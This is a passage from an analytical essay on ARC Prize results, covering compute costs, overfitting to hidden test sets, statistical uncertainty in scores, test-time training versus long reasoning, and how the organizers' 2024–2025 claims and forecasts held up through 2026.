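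These figures leave out the cost of training before the test. Vakde's small network is a rare exception, since its total cost of 67 cents includes training, which comes to less than a fifth of a cent for each of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1. A similar calculation for o3 or Gemini would have to include a share of the model's training cost, and there is no obvious way to set that share because many other people use the model for other work.

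### One model with and without the time limit

The closest thing to a controlled experiment uses Qwen3.8-27B. ARC Prize tested it without the twelve-hour limit, and Thang and Phuong ran it on the contest machine. Both tests used the semi-private tasks.

| Version | No time limit | Contest machine |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, low reasoning effort | 22.8% | 9.86% |
| Original model, highest reasoning effort | 42.36% | 26.81% |
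| Fine-tuned model with better scheduling and program checks | Not tested | 44.03% |

The unlimited test at the highest effort cost $0.45 per task, which at the model's listed output price pays for at most about 176,000 tokens, twice the contest's average allowance. The contest version still scored slightly higher.

The time limit may still have lowered the score, because only the contest version had the better scheduling and program checks, which could have offset the loss. The second row is a better comparison, and its contest run scored almost 16 points lower. But the time limit may not explain all of that difference. At low effort the model should write less and need less time, yet the contest run still scored 13 points lower. The contest machine used compressed weights and different software, which may have lowered the score in both rows.

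Measuring the effect of the limit properly would require running the improved program without it, but results on the public tasks give a rough estimate. The original model scored 54.03% with two attempts of up to 64,000 tokens and a program after each. The fine-tuned model scored 44.5% when its second attempt could use only 32,000 tokens, which is closer to what the contest allows. The limit may therefore have lowered the score by about ten points, although the two tests also used different sampling settings and weights.

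The experiment covers only a doubling of the token budget for one mid-sized model. In December 2025, the best uncapped systems used different models and cost 79 to 155 times as much per task as NVARC's entry. Better scheduling made up for a factor of two, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have closed a gap of about 100 times.

### Did the gap show waste or the value of scale?

As of December 2025, NVARC's program had solved nearly half as many tasks as GPT-5.2 Pro for about 1% of the cost. A reader at the time could have concluded either that large systems were wasteful, or that the other half of the tasks GPT-5.2 Pro solved needed large models and long reasoning, and no amount of tuning would get a small system that far.

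In the 2026 contest, Chen's program solved more than 90% of the private tasks for at most $0.21 each, on the same hardware NVARC had used. Nine months earlier, Deep Think had cost 65 times as much per task and scored lower. Once better programs and models existed, solving these puzzles therefore didn't require the large budgets of the previous winter.

The 76-million-parameter model is further evidence of waste. If its reported score of 35.69% is right, it beat Gemini 3 Pro's 31% without any language training. Most of the knowledge in a large language model seems unnecessary for puzzles at that level. The comparison is a little unfair, because Gemini also answers questions on many other subjects, while the small model's makers trained it for the contest.

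Still, scale gave uncapped systems a real advantage. They reached 54%, 72.9% and 84.6% first, using general-purpose models, while capped teams spent months building programs for one kind of puzzle. Many capped teams also benefited indirectly from large-scale training, since they started from open-weight models or, like NVARC, used large models to create practice puzzles.

The cost of uncapped systems also fell quickly. Less than 14 months after the o3 announcement, Land's system scored 94.5% on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 for $11.40 each. It beat o3's best score by seven points at less than a thousandth of o3's revised cost. So a large part of the gap was the extra expense of being first to reach such scores, which later uncapped systems also avoided.

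The 2026 results are a weaker test of whether large models still have an advantage. No system can score above 100%, so the best commercial model can be at most 8.75 points ahead of Chen's program on ARC-AGI-2, however much better it is at harder problems.

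## Can the hidden-test scores be trusted?

The comparisons so far use a score on 100 or 120 hidden tasks to measure how well a program solves new puzzles in general. That score can be misleading even if nobody cheats and Kaggle counts every correct grid.

### The same 100 tasks in four contests

The private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 stayed the same from 2019 through 2024, and all four contests in that period used them for live scores. In their ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on these tasks. That may be too low, since teams submitted 17,789 entries in 2024 alone, though some probably failed and got no score.

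Each score reveals a little about the hidden tasks. Suppose a hidden set has only four tasks, and a team is unsure about two details of its program. Every version of the program would solve half of puzzles in general.

| Run | Change to the program | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 of 4 |
| 2 | Count diagonal neighbors as touching | 3 of 4 |
| 3 | Also treat the most common color as background | 2 of 4 |

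The team keeps the first change, drops the second and reports a score of 75%. It has followed the rules, but its program would still solve only half of new puzzles. In 2024, the ARChitects similarly chose their search threshold partly by its effect on the private score.

A team could also probe the hidden set on purpose. It might take a program that solves 40 tasks and make it skip every task with a grid more than 20 cells wide. If the score falls to 31, nine of the tasks the program had solved contain grids that wide.

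In theory, 10,000 scores could carry enough information to specify 200 output grids of 10 by 10 cells, twice the number of private tasks. A score out of 100 has 101 possible values, so it carries at most 6.7 bits of information, roughly the answers to seven yes-or-no questions. Specifying one such grid takes about 332 bits, or 50 scores. In practice, teams learn far less, because most scores are close to what they expected and rival teams don't pool what they learn.

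Scores on another set of tasks suggest that overfitting to the private tasks had only a small effect, though Chollet and colleagues call the risk substantial. The organizers added ARC-AGI-1's 100 semi-private tasks in mid-2024 and never used them for the contest leaderboard. The ARChitects' winning program scored 53.5% on the old private tasks and 56.0% on the semi-private ones. The 2020 winner scored 20% and 17.0%. If either program had owed much of its score to tuning on the private tasks, it should have done much worse on the semi-private ones. An effect of a few points is still possible, because each set has only 100 tasks and the two may differ in difficulty.

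In their 2024 report, Chollet and the other organizers proposed fixing this by using one set of tasks for live scores and another for the final ranking, and they did so in 2025. The 2026 contest apparently reused the 120 private tasks from 2025, but entrants had seen private scores only after the 2025 contest closed, so they had much less to learn from than the 2024 entrants did.

### What the pooled 2020 entries mean

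An accurate score can also measure the wrong thing. When pooled, the 2020 entries solved 49% of the private tasks, but mostly by brute force.

Chollet and colleagues went too far in their 2024 report when they wrote that brute-force search could technically have scored 49% as early as 2020. The 49% counts a task as solved if any entry solved it, but a real program would have to choose two answers from all those entries without knowing which were right. By the end of 2024, the best score from a single brute-force entry was 40%, by alijs.

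The pooled result still affects how to interpret the 2024 scores. The ARChitects earned 53.5 tasks' worth of credit, so they must have solved at least a few tasks that no 2020 entry had solved. But 2020 entries could have already solved as many as 49 of their tasks by brute force.

For ARC-AGI-2, the organizers removed the tasks that 2020 entries had solved and looked for tasks that were too similar. Reviewers compared the candidates by eye and marked two as redundant if one program would probably solve both. This check makes the score more informative, because a second task that needs the same rule adds little information.

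### How much of a score is luck?

A different set of 120 tasks of the same kind would have given each program a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error. For a program that solves a share *p* of *n* tasks, it is

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

For NVARC's 24.03% on 120 tasks, this gives

√(0.2403 × 0.7597 / 120) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points

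Two standard errors on either side give a range that should contain the program's long-run score about 95% of the time.

| Entry | Score | Tasks | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects, 2024 | 53.5% | 100 | 5.0 points | 44% to 63% |
| NVARC, 2025 | 24.03% | 120 | 3.9 points | 16% to 32% |
| Yi-Chia Chen, 2026 | 91.25% | 120 | 2.6 points | 86% to 96% |

The formula slightly overstates the uncertainty, because partial credit for tasks with several test inputs makes scores vary less. It is also less accurate near 100%, where the Wilson interval works better and gives Chen a range of about 85% to 95%. Luck can't explain the rise from 24% to 91%, but it matters more near the 85% line. A program that would solve 82% of such puzzles in the long run has roughly one chance in five of reaching 85% on a set of 120.

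In 2024 the organizers wanted larger hidden sets to make the scores more reliable. The increase from 100 tasks to 120 reduces the standard error by only about 9%, and halving it would take 400 tasks.

Part of this luck comes from a program's random choices, which gave the scores in Thang and Phuong's repeated runs of the NVARC program a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The formula for a single run already includes this variation, so it should not be added again. At a score of 29%, the standard error is 4.1 points, and the random choices account for about a fifth of the variance (1.94² ÷ 4.1²). The rest comes from which tasks happen to be in the set, so repeating the run can't remove most of the uncertainty.

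The ranking is more reliable than the scores, because all teams face the same tasks. If other programs' scores vary as much as NVARC's, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.7 points, so NVARC's 7.5-point lead over the ARChitects in 2025 is very unlikely to be luck. The ARChitects' 3.9-point lead over MindsAI, which was worth an extra $5,000 in prize money, could more easily be luck, because two equally good programs would finish at least that far apart about one time in six.

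### The best of many runs

A team that runs the same program several times and reports the best score will overstate how good the program is. With a standard deviation of 1.94 points, the best of five runs should be about 2.3 points above the average, and the best of 20 about 3.6 points above it. In Thang and Phuong's five runs of their best NVARC version, the highest score was 1.8 points above the average.

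Thang and Phuong made 189 runs on the semi-private tasks in 2026, so picking the best ones could have inflated their results a great deal. They avoid this for the NVARC model by reporting averages. They had too few repeated runs of the two Qwen models to do the same, so the 56.67% for Flash-Next comes from a single run, the highest-scoring of all. Luck probably added only a point or two, because the two runs before it, with almost the same program, scored 54.44% and 55.28%.

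Thang and Phuong also used those 189 scores to make decisions about the program, as in the example with four tasks. Comparing the results with scores on public tasks gives some indication of whether this tuned the program to the semi-private set. The fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B scored 44.03% on the semi-private tasks. With a similar schedule, it scored 44.5% on the public evaluation tasks and 42.5% on a group of public tasks kept out of its training. If the program had been heavily tuned to the semi-private set, it should have done clearly better there. This check is rough because that last group has only 45 test inputs.

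Results on the public games allow stronger selection. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program and tests that program against what happens. Schema scored 98.98% with two Anthropic models. Opus 4.8 played every game first, Fable 5 replayed the games where Opus 4.8 had scored below 80%, and the higher score for each game counted. A contest entry can't work this way because it doesn't receive its score during the run.

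The private set is the contest's main protection against selection. A team can still submit the version that was luckiest on the semi-private tasks, but that luck mostly won't carry over to the private tasks.

### Did scores fall on the private tasks?

If teams had tuned their programs to the semi-private tasks or picked lucky runs, their scores should have dropped on the private tasks, which decided the ranking. In 2025, scores dropped for all four prize-winning teams for which both scores are available.

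| Team | Semi-private | Private | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC | 27.64% | 24.03% | 3.6 points |
| The ARChitects | 21.67% | 16.53% | 5.1 points |
| MindsAI | 15.42% | 12.64% | 2.8 points |
| Guillermo Barbadillo | 11.94% | 6.53% | 5.4 points |

The semi-private figures for MindsAI and Barbadillo come from a leaderboard that Chollet and colleagues apparently published before the contest closed. The final MindsAI and Barbadillo entries may therefore have scored higher and dropped further.

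Each drop is small enough to be due to chance. For NVARC, the standard error of the difference between two sets of 120 tasks is about 5.6 points. All four scores dropped, but the drops are not independent evidence because all the teams faced the same two sets. If the private tasks happened to be a little harder for programs, everyone's score would fall.

That explanation is plausible because the organizers matched the sets on human accuracy, and tasks that are equally hard for people may not be equally hard for programs. Lucky runs are a weaker explanation, at least for NVARC, because the model it released averaged slightly more than 27.64% in repeated runs, though that model may be stronger than the one it entered. Entrants may also have tuned their programs to the leaderboard.

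Whatever their cause, the drops affect the comparison between capped and uncapped systems. Commercial models have no private scores, so comparing their semi-private scores with a capped entry's private score probably favors the commercial models by a few points.

The same check isn't possible for the 2026 winners because the news report *ARC Prize 2026* gives Chen's private score but not the semi-private one. Chen's private score of 91.25% can be at most 8.75 points below the semi-private score, since no score can exceed 100%, and the private score is the one that live feedback could influence least. The report also says that all the winning programs are open source and run offline, so others can test them on new puzzles.

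### Public scores and hidden scores

For systems outside the contest, we can compare scores on the public tasks with scores on the semi-private ones. Most of the results below come from the 2024 leaderboard in the report by Chollet and colleagues. The last result is for Land's 2026 system. Land tested it on the public tasks himself, and ARC Prize tested it on the hidden ones.

| System | Benchmark | Public | Semi-private | Gap |
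|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | ARC-AGI-1 | 62.8% | 47.5% | 15.3 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 14% | 7 points |
| Jeremy Berman | ARC-AGI-1 | 58.5% | 53.6% | 4.9 points |
| GPT-4o | ARC-AGI-1 | 9% | 5% | 4 points |
| Gemini 1.5 | ARC-AGI-1 | 8% | 4.5% | 3.5 points |
| o1-preview | ARC-AGI-1 | 21% | 18% | 3 points |
| Ryan Greenblatt | ARC-AGI-1 | 42% | 43% | −1 point |
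| Land | ARC-AGI-2 | 76.11% | 72.9% | 3.2 points |

Akyürek and colleagues scored 15.3 points higher on the public tasks than on the hidden ones. Their result therefore counts as overfitted under the organizers' ten-point rule, but Chollet and colleagues list it without marking it as overfitted. The four commercial models, which weren't tuned for the contest, also did better on the public tasks, by 4.4 points on average. About a third of the 15.3-point gap may therefore arise because the public tasks are easier or were in the models' training data. The remaining 11 points are hard to explain without some overfitting to the public set.

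The gap between Land's public and hidden scores is well within what chance would produce. The close match is a good sign, since he had developed his system using public tasks. ARC Prize ran the hidden test and Land could not see its logs, so his analysis of why the system succeeds or fails rests entirely on the public run.

### Overfitting without seeing the test

Hiding the test tasks doesn't prevent overfitting if a model has trained on enough similar puzzles. Chollet and colleagues argue in their 2025 report that this was already happening with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

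Their evidence comes from a test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the grids as tables of digits, and the prompt did not mention ARC or any colors. Its reasoning still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colors ARC assigns to those digits. Matching ten colors to ten digits at random would get both right one time in 90. This numbering is also not the most common one elsewhere, since computer terminals usually use 3 for yellow and 6 for cyan.

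The example is good evidence that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material in training, which is unsurprising because the public tasks, many solutions and much discussion have been online for years. It is not evidence that the model had seen any hidden task, and knowing that 3 means green doesn't help much with finding a task's rule.

The evidence from colors also doesn't show how much such practice raises scores. Chollet and colleagues write that they "cannot precisely quantify" the effect and can't tell whether companies have practiced this way by accident or on purpose.

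The organizers matched the public and hidden tasks of ARC-AGI-2 so that a score on one set would predict the score on another. This conflicts with their aim of making the test hard to practice for, because the similarity also makes the public tasks useful for practice. If the hidden set were full of unfamiliar kinds of puzzle, practice would help less, but teams could no longer use the public tasks to estimate their scores.

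Calling this "overfitting" is debatable, because the models solve tasks that, as far as anyone knows, they have not seen, which a program that memorizes answers could not do. People also get better at puzzles with practice. But the benchmark is meant to measure how well a system handles something new, and ARC puzzles are much less new to a model that has worked through a huge number of similar ones. The high scores are therefore good evidence that models can solve ARC puzzles, but weaker evidence that they would learn an unrelated skill as easily.

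Researchers could measure part of the effect by disguising the tasks while keeping every rule the same, for instance by replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols or storing the grids in a different format. If a model's score fell sharply, some of its original success must have depended on recognizing ARC. But a model could also have learned the types of rule that ARC puzzles use, and a disguise wouldn't remove that advantage.

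The organizers responded with ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games are deliberately different from its public ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower on the hidden games, but they are also harder, so the gap doesn't show how much practice on the public games helped.

### Hidden tasks on other companies' servers

Every verified test of a commercial model sends the semi-private tasks to the company that runs the model. In 2025 alone, ARC Prize worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI to verify their systems. A company that keeps those requests has a copy of the hidden tasks. Its staff could look at them, or they could accidentally end up in a later model's training data.

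In June 2026, a disagreement over the storage of customers' requests delayed ARC Prize's verified tests of Anthropic's Fable 5. A promise not to train on the requests would not fully remove the problem, since outsiders can't check what happens to stored data. But refusing to test a model leaves readers with only results that ARC Prize has not verified, such as the 98.98% that Zeng and colleagues published in July.

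Verified tests of Anthropic's models had resumed by December, when ARC Prize reported a score for the newer Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* doesn't mention the dispute or how the two sides settled it.

No published result points to a leak. If a company had trained a model on the semi-private tasks, the model should do unusually well on them compared with the public tasks. Land's system, which sends its tasks to OpenAI and Google models, did slightly worse on the semi-private tasks than on the public ones. But this is weak evidence, because the public tasks are online and may have been in the training data too.

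If a company trained an open-weight model on leaked semi-private tasks, contest entrants who used that model would also get inflated scores on the live leaderboard, without knowing why. Their private scores would not be inflated, because no AI company receives the private tasks.

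## Was test-time adaptation a break with earlier AI, as the organizers claimed?

In their 2024 report, the organizers, Chollet and colleagues, argued from the contest results that a language model with fixed weights can only apply patterns it has memorized, so it fails on puzzles that are new to it. They wrote that every leading language model that produced its answers directly used test-time training, and that no such model scored above 11% without it. The other high scores came from program search, which also does most of its computation after it receives the puzzle. The organizers call all such methods test-time adaptation.

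The 11% figure was too low even then. The same report lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14% on the semi-private tasks with an ordinary prompt. Cole and Osman later reported 18% on the private tasks for a model that used voting but no test-time training. Still, both scores are far below the 53.5% that won the contest.

Chollet took the argument further in December 2024, after the o3 preview scored 75.7%. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), he describes a language model as a store of millions of small programs. A prompt retrieves one and the model runs it, a process he calls "memorize, fetch, apply". A new puzzle may need a combination of these programs that the model has never stored. Chollet argued that earlier language models could not build such combinations and that OpenAI's reasoning models could.

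A year later, the organizers' main theme was the refinement loop, which is repeated improvement guided by feedback. Chollet and colleagues apply the term to weight updates, evolutionary program search and chains of thought that a second model checks. They also interpret a chain of thought as a program written in ordinary language. ARC Prize made the strongest claim in its post on the 2025 results, where it wrote that "refinement is intelligence".

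### What would prove the claim wrong?

Each version of the claim needs a different counterexample.

| Version | Claim | Possible counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 report | A model with fixed weights that draws the grid directly will fail | Such a model with a high score on hidden tasks |
| o3 commentary | A model must build a new program for each new puzzle | A high-scoring model that only retrieves stored programs |
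| 2025 report | Refinement loops drive progress | A high-scoring system that never improves a draft in response to feedback |

Nobody can yet look inside a large model and reliably tell a retrieved program from a new one, so the claim in the o3 commentary is very hard to test. The 2024 report's claim is much easier, though it also has an unclear boundary. A model with fixed weights still reads the example pairs, and its answer depends on them. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, call this in-context learning and describe it as adaptation without parameter updates. In symbols, if *D* is the set of examples, *x* the test input and θ the weights, the two methods are

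fixed weights: *y* = *f*(*x*, *D*; θ)

test-time training: *y* = *f*(*x*, *D*; θ_D), where θ_D is θ after training on *D*

The answer *y* depends on the examples in both cases. The cases differ in how much computation the program does on the examples before it answers, and in whether it stores the result in its weights. The best test is therefore to keep the model the same and vary the amount of computation.

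### What Akyürek and colleagues found

Akyürek and colleagues ran this kind of test with a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They first fine-tuned it on synthetic puzzles, then chose 80 public evaluation tasks from ARC-AGI-1, 20 at each of four difficulty levels. For each task, they trained a separate adapter on up to 250 practice puzzles, which they made by holding back one example at a time and augmenting the result. They then changed one part of the method at a time.

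| Version | Tasks solved out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| Training only on the held-back output, not the other example outputs | 26 |
| One adapter shared by all tasks | 22 |
| Training on each pair alone, without the other pairs as context | 18 |
| No augmentation | 13 |
| No test-time training | 5 |

(The paper gives the first and last results as 29% and 5%, but they must be numbers of tasks. It describes a drop of 11 tasks as 38%, and 11 is 38% of 29.)

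Training on single pairs worked much less well because it doesn't teach the model to work out a rule from several pairs and apply it to another input, which the puzzles require. An adapter shared across puzzles also did worse. According to the team, all the puzzles look alike to the model, so what it learns from one can interfere with another.

An 8-billion-parameter model's score on all 400 public evaluation tasks rose from 18.3% to 47.1% when the team added test-time training. Some of that gain came from voting over augmented versions of each task, which the team added at the same time. Most of it probably came from the weight updates, since Franzen and colleagues measured a gain of 26.2 points from test-time training alone with a model of the same size.

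Chollet and colleagues compare test-time training to program search. In their view, program search combines a few basic operations in long sequences, while test-time training makes small changes to a vast number of specialized functions already in the weights. One of Akyürek's results fits this comparison. Li and colleagues had built one model that wrote programs and another that drew grids directly. The grid-drawing model solved 42.2% of the puzzles that the program-writing model could solve, and 73.5% with Akyürek's version of test-time training.

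The method helped much less outside ARC. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 mostly text-based reasoning tasks, it raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%. Scores rose by at least two points on 12 tasks and fell by at least two points on two others. On one of those two, evaluating logical expressions, accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Akyürek and colleagues suspect that weight updates help with unfamiliar patterns but not with step-by-step calculation. If so, ARC puzzles are an unusually favorable test for the method.

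### One model, two ways of using it

Direct prompting gave very low scores in 2024, such as GPT-4o's 5% on the semi-private tasks. Scores had barely risen as models grew larger, from 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 2% for GPT-4 in 2023, according to a list by Mike Knoop in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). OpenAI's first reasoning models did better, with 21% for o1-preview and about 50% for o1 Pro. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did not reason at length, matched o1-preview's 21% on the public tasks.

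Each row of the following results uses the same model twice, because comparisons between different models can't separate the effect of adaptation from that of a better model.

| Kind of adaptation | Model | Test | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates (and voting) | Akyürek's 8-billion-parameter model | ARC-AGI-1, public | 18.3% | 47.1% |
| Program search | GPT-4o, with Greenblatt's software | ARC-AGI-1, semi-private | 5% | 43% |
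| Long reasoning | Qwen3.8-27B, no time limit | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private | 1.5% | 42.36% |

This is strong evidence for the 2024 claim that models do badly when they answer immediately. Qwen's 1.5% may make the effect look larger than it is, because the model is designed to reason before answering. NVARC's model, which outputs grids directly, still scored 10.42% without test-time training and search, with some help from a larger model.

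The GPT-4o result also conflicts with Chollet's remark in his o3 commentary that nobody could have matched o3 by giving GPT-4 more computing power. Extra computing power and a program to check its work raised GPT-4o's score more than eightfold, though it didn't match o3.

### How does o3 work?

Chollet, who said he was speculating, guessed that o3 searched possible chains of thought, somewhat as AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, searches possible moves. Such a system would extend several unfinished lines of reasoning and use a second model to evaluate which were worth continuing.

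OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese gave a simpler account. Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes him as calling o1 "just an LLM trained with RL" and as saying that o3 took the same training further. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model tries many responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Denny Zhou, who worked on reasoning at Google DeepMind, called the combination of search and current RL a "dead end".

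Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued that o3's token counts needed no hidden search. ARC Prize's figures for the 100 semi-private tasks allow a simple check:

```
Cheaper run:    33.5 million tokens ÷ 100 tasks ÷ 6 samples     ≈ 56,000 per sample
Expensive run:  5.7 billion tokens  ÷ 100 tasks ÷ 1,024 samples ≈ 56,000 per sample
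```

The expensive run evidently produced more samples of the same length. Interconnects suggests that o3 then submitted the most common answer. A single chain of thought can be 56,000 tokens long, and Qwen3.8-27B often wrote more than that on the contest machine, but the calculation doesn't rule out a search within each sample. The sample lengths match less well on the public tasks, with about 46,000 tokens per sample in the cheaper run and 23,000 in the expensive one.

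In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024), Lambert explains how a single model could appear to search. During training, the model attempts many problems with answers that a computer can check, and habits that lead to correct answers, such as stopping to check an earlier step, become more common. The exploration therefore happens mainly in training, and during the test the model writes one long text in which it proposes, checks and abandons ideas. Lambert had originally guessed that o1 searched during the test.

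OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports the simpler account. It compares two systems on the six problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. For a version of o1, OpenAI's researchers designed an elaborate selection procedure. They generated 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked the groups. This system scored 213 points. Without that procedure, a version of o3 scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. For o3, the researchers generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computing.

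The o3 model had also learned to check its own work. It often wrote a slow, simple program alongside a fast one and compared their outputs. OpenAI says such strategies emerged from reinforcement learning. This is a company's account of its own product, and it concerns programming, not grid puzzles. But nobody has produced comparable evidence for a separate search, so Chollet was probably wrong to guess that o3 used one.

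That affects only some of his conclusions. He wrote that o3's improvement "proves that architecture is everything", which doesn't follow if o3 was a language model like its predecessors but trained differently. ARC Prize had also described o1 as moving beyond pure deep learning, but training a neural network with reinforcement learning is still deep learning. The central claim still holds, because a model that tries out ideas for 56,000 tokens is doing a lot of work on the new puzzle.

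o3's score may not have come from adaptation alone. OpenAI had trained the preview version on 75% of the public training tasks, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.

### Is the category too broad to test?

Weight updates, program search and long reasoning have little in common beyond taking time.

| Method | What changes during the test | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|
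| Weight updates | The model's weights | Errors on held-back examples |
| Program search | A written program | Whether it reproduces the examples |
| Long reasoning | The text written so far | Usually the model's own judgment |

If a model's own judgment counts as feedback, almost any long chain of thought is a refinement loop, and only systems that answer immediately are excluded. The claim that "refinement loops drive progress" then means little more than that hard puzzles take work, which few people would dispute.

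Read strictly, however, the definition excludes systems the organizers want to include. Their 2025 report describes a loop that runs separately for each task, but the ARChitects' winning entry in 2024 trained one adapter on 50 tasks at a time, and Vakde's small network learns all the puzzles together. If o3 only took a vote among 1,024 separate samples, that step wasn't refinement either, since no sample could improve on another.

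Short chains of thought are a further difficulty for the organizers' claim. Chollet and colleagues cite an easy puzzle on which Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000 as evidence that stronger reasoning modes write longer programs. But 96 tokens is only a few sentences, so the example also shows that Gemini 3 Pro needed almost no refinement to solve the puzzle.

But one easy task can't refute the general claim. Harder puzzles seem to need long reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro cost $0.81 per task on ARC-AGI-2, which would pay for about 40,000 tokens at an assumed price of $20 per million, and almost none of Qwen3.8-27B's attempts at the public evaluation tasks finished within 16,000 tokens.

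Narrower claims about refinement are easier to test, and the results from earlier sections are mixed. Poetiq's loop helped Gemini 3 Pro a lot, but Land did better with independent attempts. Letting Qwen3.8-Flash-Next test programs while it reasoned made almost no difference. A single check after Qwen3.8-27B answered, with no loop, clearly helped. Repeated passes doubled the Hierarchical Reasoning Model's score, although that model gets no outside feedback during the test.

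The benefit sometimes came from checking, sometimes from repetition and sometimes from making more attempts. The organizers' broad term, "refinement loops", is useful for grouping research, but it doesn't explain why the programs work and can't be used to predict which of the three a new program needs.

### Weight updates or long reasoning?

In 2024, Chollet and colleagues expected test-time training to become the main way for language models to handle unfamiliar tasks. The winning entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on it. The methods of the four teams that passed 85% in 2026 are harder to establish. The news report *ARC Prize 2026* mentions "test-time adaptation", but the organizers define the term so broadly that it could cover nearly any serious entry.

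The best-documented 2026 entries, described in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, suggest that long reasoning works better than test-time adaptation. On the same machine, NVARC's model, which updated its weights for each task, averaged 33.06% at best, while the two Qwen models, which used long reasoning and checked programs, reached 44.03% and 56.67%.

The Qwen models solved more than half of the semi-private tasks without updating their weights during the contest run. This would refute the organizers' claim if it were only about test-time training. The organizers' wider claim about adaptation still holds, because both models did a great deal of work on each puzzle before answering.

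The comparison doesn't prove that reasoning is the better method, because the reasoning models are also much larger. A fair test would give the same model twelve hours for weight updates and, in a separate run, twelve hours for reasoning. The two approaches may work well together, although the one combination that Thang and Phuong describe did worse than Qwen3.8-27B alone.

Testing programs on the examples also addresses a weakness that Chollet had pointed out in o3. A chain of thought in ordinary language can't be run on the examples, so only another model can judge it, and that model may be wrong. When Qwen turns its rule into Python, the software can test the rule by running it. Program search without a neural network remains far behind, with Case and Danger's AlexNot scoring 13.33%.

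### Older than the prize

None of these methods began with the ARC Prize. Akyürek and colleagues trace weight updates during a test to research on "local learning" from 1992, and a 2020 study used such updates to help image classifiers handle unfamiliar kinds of images. An entry using program search won the first ARC contest in 2020, when no deep-learning entry scored above 1%. When Chollet released the puzzles in 2019, he suggested that neural networks could guide such a search.

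The break was therefore with the large language models of roughly 2019 to 2023, which companies improved mainly by making them bigger and which usually answered straight away. The organizers were right that, compared with those models, something important had changed by the end of 2024. But they overstated how different the new systems were, because the best evidence suggests that o3 was still a language model, trained further to work on a problem for much longer.

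## How have the organizers' conclusions about progress held up?

Besides the claim about test-time adaptation, the organizers drew conclusions about how fast AI was approaching general intelligence and what stood in the way. Most of these are now old enough to check.

### Had progress stalled?

In their 2024 report, Chollet and colleagues argued that progress toward AGI had stalled between 2020 and early 2024. AI systems had grown larger and memorized more, but in their view had not become more general. They cited benchmark results as evidence, since the top contest score had risen only from 20% to 33% in four years and GPT-4o scored 5% when prompted directly.

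This reasoning depends on ARC scores measuring generality. The same report gives a reason to doubt that they do, since brute-force entries had together solved nearly half of the private tasks. The stall was also partly due to how people used the models, since Greenblatt got 43% with GPT-4o by having it write and test thousands of programs.

When ARC Prize announced its 2024 winners that December, it said that AGI progress was "no longer stalled" but that new ideas were still needed. The organizers also described SB-1047, a California bill on the existential risks of AI, as a product of the belief that ever larger models would lead to AGI. They agreed with Governor Newsom's veto because AGI still required innovation.

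In both the post and the report, the organizers called the unclaimed Grand Prize "strong evidence that the solution does not yet exist". Two weeks after the post, o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, which Chollet called a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The organizers' conclusion still held for entries under the compute cap, since o3 was far too expensive to qualify. But the contest excluded commercial models, so the unclaimed prize was no evidence about what the companies that make them could do.

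If OpenAI's training method counts as a new idea, the organizers were right that the benchmark needed one but wrong to suggest that it was still missing. The point about SB-1047 has a similar weakness, because a law about future risks has to consider how soon new ideas might arrive, which can't be inferred from the need for them.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, a talk abstract, Chollet (2025) makes the narrower claim that large-scale pretraining, a model's initial training on huge amounts of data, "has plateaued on true generalization". One result in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* fits this claim. Thang and Phuong trained Qwen3.8-27B on 37,201 puzzle examples to answer without reasoning, and it scored 2.08% on the semi-private tasks, close to the original model's 1.5%. But the original did far better when it could reason, so immediate answers are a poor measure of what a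 model gains from pretraining.

### Forecasts about methods

The organizers also predicted which methods would work.

| Forecast | Report | What happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beating ARC-AGI may not take massive computing | 2024 | Four capped entries passed 85% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 |
| Program search guided by neural networks will pull away from brute force | 2024 | Zhu's method reached 88% on public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while the 2020 winner scored 1.6% on semi-private ones |
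| Every leading AI system will adopt program synthesis and related search within 12 to 24 months | 2024 | Leading models reason at length, but there is little evidence that they search over programs internally |
| Test-time training, or something derived from it, will become popular from 2026 | 2024 | The best-documented 2026 entries did better without it |
| Companies will build refinement software into their own products | 2025 | Partly true, since OpenAI's products now manage a model's memory during long tasks |
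| ARC-AGI-3 will stimulate entirely new ideas | 2025 | GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% within six months of the launch |

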